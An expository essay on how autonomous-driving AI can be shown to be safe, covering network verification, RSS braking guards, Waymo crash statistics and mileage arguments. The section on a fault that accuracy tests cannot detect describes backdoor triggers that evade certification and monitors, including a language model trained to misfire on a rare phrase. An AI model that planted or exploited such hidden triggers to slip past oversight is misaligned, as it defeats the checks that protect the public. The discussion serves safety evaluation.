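Proofs about neural networks are possible but much harder. In a common type of network, each unit sums its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the rest is simple arithmetic, but *n* units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that excludes most of these patterns without trying them one by one. They used it to prove properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu. Each network had 300 of these units and so up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) patterns, and some of the proofs took hours.

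These networks received a few named quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so the researchers could write down precisely what to prove. Nobody has a formula that separates all camera images of pedestrians from all other images. Engineers therefore usually prove *local robustness* for image networks, which means that no change to one particular image, up to a certain size *ε*, can alter the output.

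One way to prove that small input changes won't alter a network's output is to calculate the range of values each unit can take, one unit after another. Suppose a detector subtracts a dark pixel of brightness 0.2 from a bright one of 0.8 and reports an edge if the result is above 0.3. If each pixel can vary by 0.1, the difference must lie between 0.4 and 0.8, so the detector always reports the edge. If each can vary by 0.2, the difference may be as low as 0.2 and the proof fails. In a deep network, the calculated ranges tend to be wider than the real ones because the method assumes that every unit can reach its worst-case value at the same time. The proof may therefore fail even when the output would not change.

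Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that formal methods didn't yet scale to many of the networks in industrial use. The international competition for verification programs has included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the programs only have to prove something about small changes to single images. Alpamayo-R1, the driving model that writes out its reasoning, has about ten billion weights.

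Researchers have made the changes more realistic. DeepCert, a tool from Paterson and colleagues, models fog, and they illustrate how it might show that a stop-sign detector meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5. The proof covers the images in the verification set and depends on how well the formula imitates fog. It does not establish whether the original output was right, so a detector could be proved robust even if it misses a pedestrian in the original image and under every small change.

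### A guard around the planner

A proof about a small component can be enough to limit what a large one does. A *rule-based guard*, for example, is a separate component with explicit rules that can overrule a learned planner. The validation layer that checks trajectories in Waymo's cars plays a similar role. Farrell and colleagues describe an industrial example in which a monitor checked that an overhead robot in a simulated warehouse kept its distance from a human worker.

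For cars, the best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. Its rule for following another car gives the smallest safe gap:

*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*

Here *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind, *v*₂ is the speed of the leader and *t* is the response time. During the response time, the car behind may still accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the leader brakes at no more than *B*. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

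Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The car behind covers 10 metres at its original speed during the response time and another 0.25 metres because it accelerates. It is then travelling at 21 m/s and needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The leader stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

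which the car covers in about two seconds.

With that gap, the car behind stops just short of the leader even if both do the worst that the assumptions allow. In this example, the car behind is never slower than the leader, so the gap is smallest when the car behind stops, and the cars cannot collide before then.

The assumptions matter a great deal:

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
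| None | 40.4 m |
| The car behind can also brake at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| The response time is 1 second | 56.5 m |
| The leader is standing still | 65.4 m |
| The car behind can brake at only 2 m/s² on a slippery road | 95.5 m |

A company that assumes its car always brakes at 8 m/s² could let it follow much more closely, and the gap would still count as safe under the same formula. A regulator can dispute the numbers because they are visible.

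The guard compares the actual gap with this distance many times a second. It lets the planner's command through while the gap is large enough and brakes when it isn't. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner produced its command, so it remains valid when the company retrains the planner. It assumes only that the car can't accelerate at more than 2 m/s², which a simple limiter can enforce, and that the guard can always apply the brakes. Engineers can check the guard without examining the planner. They can also trace the guard in the conventional way, from the requirement to the formula, to the code, and to tests at gaps of 40.3 and 40.5 metres.

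The guarantee applies only to situations the rule covers. If another car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the gap is already too small and the guard may be unable to prevent a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has further rules for cutting in, right of way and limited visibility, but they aim to ensure that a car following them never causes an accident, and it could still be involved in one. The formula can also fail if the car in front hits something and stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

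The guard's most serious limitation is that it depends on perception for its input. If perception misses the car ahead, the guard has no gap to compare and doesn't intervene. A smaller error can also keep it from braking when it should. If the true gap is 45 metres and the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s, the safe gap is 51.3 metres and the guard should brake, but it won't if perception measures that car's speed as 20 m/s. Perception can also report a vehicle that isn't there, and if the guard brakes hard for it, it may cause a rear-end collision, as Zoox's cars did when they braked unnecessarily.

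Designers can give the guard its own sensors, such as a radar, so that it doesn't rely on the planner's cameras. In a made-up example, each system misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters. But suppose all the misses happen in heavy spray, which affects 1% of encounters and makes each system miss 10% of obstacles. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall, yet both miss the same obstacle in 1% × 10% × 10% of encounters, or once in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. Engineers can't discover this from a proof about the guard's formula, so they have to measure how often the two systems fail together, both in spray and in clear weather.

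## Can a machine be shown to be safe without being understood?

A company could base its safety case on results without explaining its driving network. If its cars have driven far enough and hurt fewer people than human drivers would have, perhaps nobody needs to know what the network's internal numbers stand for.

### The case for judging by results

Doctors rely on treatments they can't explain. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that they prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and lithium for decades without knowing how it worked. They did have evidence that patients got better. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation, and that medicine should judge black-box models the same way.

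Plausible explanations have misled doctors. In the 1980s they gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these were a warning sign of sudden death. A 1989 trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave a more general defence in 2018, based on *reliabilism*, a theory of knowledge associated with Alvin Goldman. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. People trust their eyesight on this basis. Durán and Formanek extended the idea to computer simulations that nobody could check step by step, and Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied it to medical AI. Besides a good track record, Durán and Formanek list three other grounds for trust: checks that the program does what its designers intended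 and matches reality, tests of its robustness, and expert knowledge.

Society also accepts human drivers without examining their brains. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the association of US state road-safety offices complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the human record. The complaint about a double standard is fair, but a driving test is weaker evidence about a network than about a person. An examiner who sees a learner stop for one pedestrian can assume that the learner would also recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume, because people see in much the same way. A network that stopped for the same pedestrian might have been responding to the crosswalk instead. A short test is enough for people only because so much is already known about them, so a network needs a much longer record.

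### The record so far

The latest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, uses the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and similar entries left 736 crashes. Many were too minor for an ordinary driver to report, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 159 crashes, including the doubtful ones. Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel were involved in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles of driving.

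The human benchmark uses crashes reported to the police in the same urban areas, excluding freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them then. People drove about 222 billion miles there. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. In the table, a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate / human rate | 95% confidence interval |
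|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With non-fatal injuries | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Side or angle collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Car hit another from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Car was hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The interval for being hit from behind just includes 1, so we can't tell from these data whether Waymo does better there. Needless hard braking would show up in that row. Three crashes with cyclists are too few to draw a conclusion either way.

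Results also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, while in Austin two crashes put it slightly above the human rate. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove still gives a reduction of about 67%, so the mix of cities doesn't explain the overall result. Some of the drop in injuries is due to empty cars rather than good driving, since 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside.

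Waymo's own figures cover far more driving, with 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas by June 2026. They show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. About 3 crashes involved serious injury or death, while the benchmark predicts about 58. If the benchmark is exact, that is a reduction of roughly 85% to 99%, allowing for chance. The extra miles are also enough to show a reduction in injury crashes involving cyclists, with 9 compared to an expected 65. The method follows a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash.

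Rear-end crashes have fallen least, by 48%. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those the benchmark predicts.

The choice of benchmark greatly affects how safe Waymo's cars appear. In San Francisco, their injury rate is 90% lower than the human rate by Waymo's benchmark and 76% lower by that of IIHS. IIHS puts the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, but the same allowance would only raise the IIHS figure to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from geography, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars mostly drive.

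Both benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers, so they are right for measuring the effect on today's roads but set a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver would. Nobody can properly calculate the crash rate of sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tried a stricter standard using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance.

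All of this concerns one company. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. But a fleet could have a reassuring mix and still crash twice as often as people do.

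### How many miles it takes to measure a death rate

Deaths are much harder to measure than injuries because they are so rare. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is

e^(−*rn*)

This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a death, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

3 / *n*

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that a fleet of autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

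A single death raises the requirement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier estimates for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small counts, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The exact formula for rare independent events gives these distances for the same 95% confidence:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
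| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the fatality rate of a fleet as safe as human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die.

By June 2026, Waymo's fleet had driven almost 275 million miles, and the company has reported adding over 4 million a week. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death still counts in its record because the figures for human drivers also include drivers who were not at fault.

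The national rate isn't the best comparison for city streets either. The human data that Teoh and colleagues collected contain 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the 50 million Waymo miles in their study would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and none about a third of the time, so the study's finding of no fatal crashes is weak evidence of safety.

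At the same human rate, drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo's fleet would already have passed the 95% test, which seemed hopeless in 2016, if its cars had been in no more than one fatal crash, but would fall just short with two. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The calculation is rough because the human rate comes from earlier years and slightly different areas.

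### Whose record is it?

Philosophers have a standard objection to reliabilism called the *generality problem*. Any process belongs to many types, each with its own reliability, and the theory doesn't specify which type's reliability counts. A Waymo car turning left in Phoenix, for example, is an instance of "Waymo's software", "the release installed last Tuesday" and "driving towards a low sun". For driverless cars, the choice between these types has practical consequences.

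A drug stays the same molecule from the trial to the pharmacy, but a software update may give a driving network new weights every few weeks. Suppose a company with Waymo's weekly mileage replaces its software every four weeks. Each release then drives 16 million miles. Even if no one dies in those miles, the 3/*n* upper limit on the release's death rate is about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, 17 times the national rate. Waymo pools all its releases in one record. It says that this is normal practice in research on car safety, and that a separate process checks each release before it goes on the road. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the benefit of the whole programme, but confidence in the newest release then depends on that separate process.

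Injuries are common enough to give a quicker answer. Over the same 16 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have 60 injury crashes under Waymo's benchmark, while Waymo's cars would have 11 at their usual rate. A release that drove no better than people would be noticeable within a month. Using injuries to predict deaths, however, assumes that the two change together, and an update could prevent many low-speed bumps while introducing one failure at high speed.

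Similarly, Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations or other companies. Waymo's five areas have hardly any snow, so its record provides almost no evidence about how safely its cars drive in snow. The cars also travel only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Averages can also hide rare failures. A fleet might come across a person lying in the road only once in 10 million miles, or about 27 times in 271 million miles. Even if the cars handled all 27 cases well, the limit of 3/*n* would show only that they fail less than about 11% of the time in that situation. A different condition that came up once in a billion miles and led to a death every time would add only 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles to the average.

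Cars in a fleet run the same software, so they share its faults. When Waymo's software misjudged stopped school buses in Austin, many cars could repeat the mistake, whereas one human driver's lapse doesn't make other drivers lapse. If a city introduced a new road marking that the network misread, every car might fail on the same morning. The usual confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, so they are too narrow for a fleet with a fault like this. Sharing software also means that one update can repair every car.

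### A fault that accuracy tests cannot detect

These objections concern records that are too short or too narrow. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (August 2026), Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis argue that some faults go undetected however many accuracy tests are run. They prove that two models can be identical on every measure computed from their predictions even though one is dangerous.

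The proof starts with a sound model that computes a score *s*(*x*) and bases its decision on that score. It then takes an input feature *v* that is zero in every example used for certification, and defines a second model whose score is

*s*(*x*) + *W* × *v*

During certification *v* is always zero, so the two models give the same outputs and have the same accuracy, as well as the same result on any other measure calculated from the predictions and the right answers. When *v* becomes 1 in use, the second model's score shifts by *W*, which can be large enough to reverse the decision. In a demonstration, accuracy fell from 82% to 41% as *v* became active. A monitor that has seen only the certification results must raise the alarm equally often for both models, so it does no better than chance.

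In a vehicle, *v* could be a sticker that an attacker has secretly trained the network to react to, or the signal from a backup sensor that switches on only when the main one fails. It could also be a shortcut that stays harmless until the surroundings change.

The theorem rests on several assumptions, which fit vehicles to different degrees:

- The feature must be absent from the certification data. This is realistic, since no set of test drives contains everything. A second theorem covers features that are nearly absent, for which the two models' scores differ only slightly.
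- The monitor may use only predictions on that data. This roughly describes a regulator who receives test scores and crash statistics. It doesn't describe the manufacturer, who has the weights and can run the network on any input.
- The monitor must work before deployment. A fleet operator also watches its cars on the road and could notice the fault there, though perhaps only through a crash.

The proof also shows only that such models can exist. Shakhovska and colleagues say they don't claim that deployed models typically contain such a feature. Their experiments used text, medical data and other material, but no vehicles. In one, they trained a language model to react to a rare phrase. The rate at which the phrase produced the wrong answer rose from 39% to 99%, while the model's scores on clean data hardly changed.

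When a machine's owner can experiment with it, a tester who suspects *v* can set it to 1 and watch the output change, without looking inside the network. For such a machine, they go too far in concluding that detecting the fault requires reading the model's structure. But it is hard to think of *v* among millions of pixels and all their combinations.

Reading the structure might not be enough either. The explanation test in the paper uses gradients to measure how sensitive the score is to each feature, then compares the result with a trusted reference. This can detect an added term *W* × *v*, which has a slope of *W* even where *v* is zero. But if the faulty model adds *W* × max(0, *v* − 0.5) instead, the added term has a slope of zero wherever *v* is zero. Gradients taken on the certification data would then look the same for both models, and the fault would still appear when *v* reached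 1. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a fault that no practical test of a network's outputs will find, and that for some training methods even full access to the weights doesn't help.

### Staged deployment and simulation

Companies work up in stages from a closed track to 4 million miles a week. They usually begin with safety drivers, then run a few driverless cars in a small area, and expand as the evidence grows. This limits the harm from an unknown fault and gives them time to collect safety data in each new place.

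Using these stages to measure the death rate is an experiment on the public. After *n* miles without a death, the rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, and a fleet with that rate would kill three people on average over the next *n* miles. Waymo replies to demands for perfection by citing another RAND study, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than people can save more lives than waiting for much better ones. That argument is persuasive if the cars are slightly safer, but the early stages can't yet show that they are.

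Simulation can test software on rare events without hurting anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* proposes replacing billions of road miles with 118 selected test cases of 15 seconds each. It weights each case to convert passes and failures into an accident rate.

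Those 118 cases amount to half an hour of driving. If they were a random sample of dangerous situations, passing all of them would show only that the car fails in less than about 2.5% of such situations. Any stronger conclusion depends on how the cases were chosen and weighted, and therefore on somebody's knowledge of which situations matter. A simulator has the same limitation as the certification data in the theorem, because it contains only the features its builders put in. The network may also rely on different features in simulated images than in real ones.

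### When understanding is worth more than miles

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage. Nobody would develop an autonomous car without taking many precautions, the contributor argues, so it is better to ask how much driving adds to the confidence people already had in the car.

A made-up example shows how much test driving that earlier confidence can replace. Suppose a new release is either good, with 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 2. If both are equally likely at the start, 100 million miles without a death reduce the chance that it is bad to about 14%. If the engineers had reason to put that chance at 10% before the first mile, the same mileage reduces it to 1.8%. Starting from even odds, the fleet would need 222 million miles without a death to reach 1.8%, which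 is 122 million more.

Evidence that a machine is safe is useful only if it justifies the confidence people place in it. A proof about a braking guard may do so within the proof's assumptions, but heat maps that merely look sensible do not.

For some questions, understanding the model adds very little. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404, and that difference would be the same whichever input features the network used. If the streets and the software stay much the same, we will learn more about the injury rate from another 100 million miles than from any study of the weights.

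More driving of the same kind can't reveal some faults. In the Las Vegas test with the cyclist, a hundred more approaches would have produced a hundred more stops without revealing that the planner was not responding to the cyclist. Volvo's mining trucks could have driven for years within their speed limit without exposing the gap in their search for impassable ground.

A company that wants to expand from Phoenix to a snowy city has driven no relevant miles. If its engineers erase the lane markings from recorded images and the car's path wanders, they learn of a likely problem before the first winter. Knowing in advance helps little in this case, because a safety driver would find the same problem in an afternoon on a quiet snowy road. It helps much more with a child running out from behind a snowbank, because nobody can stage that with a real child and a test fleet might not encounter it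 for years.
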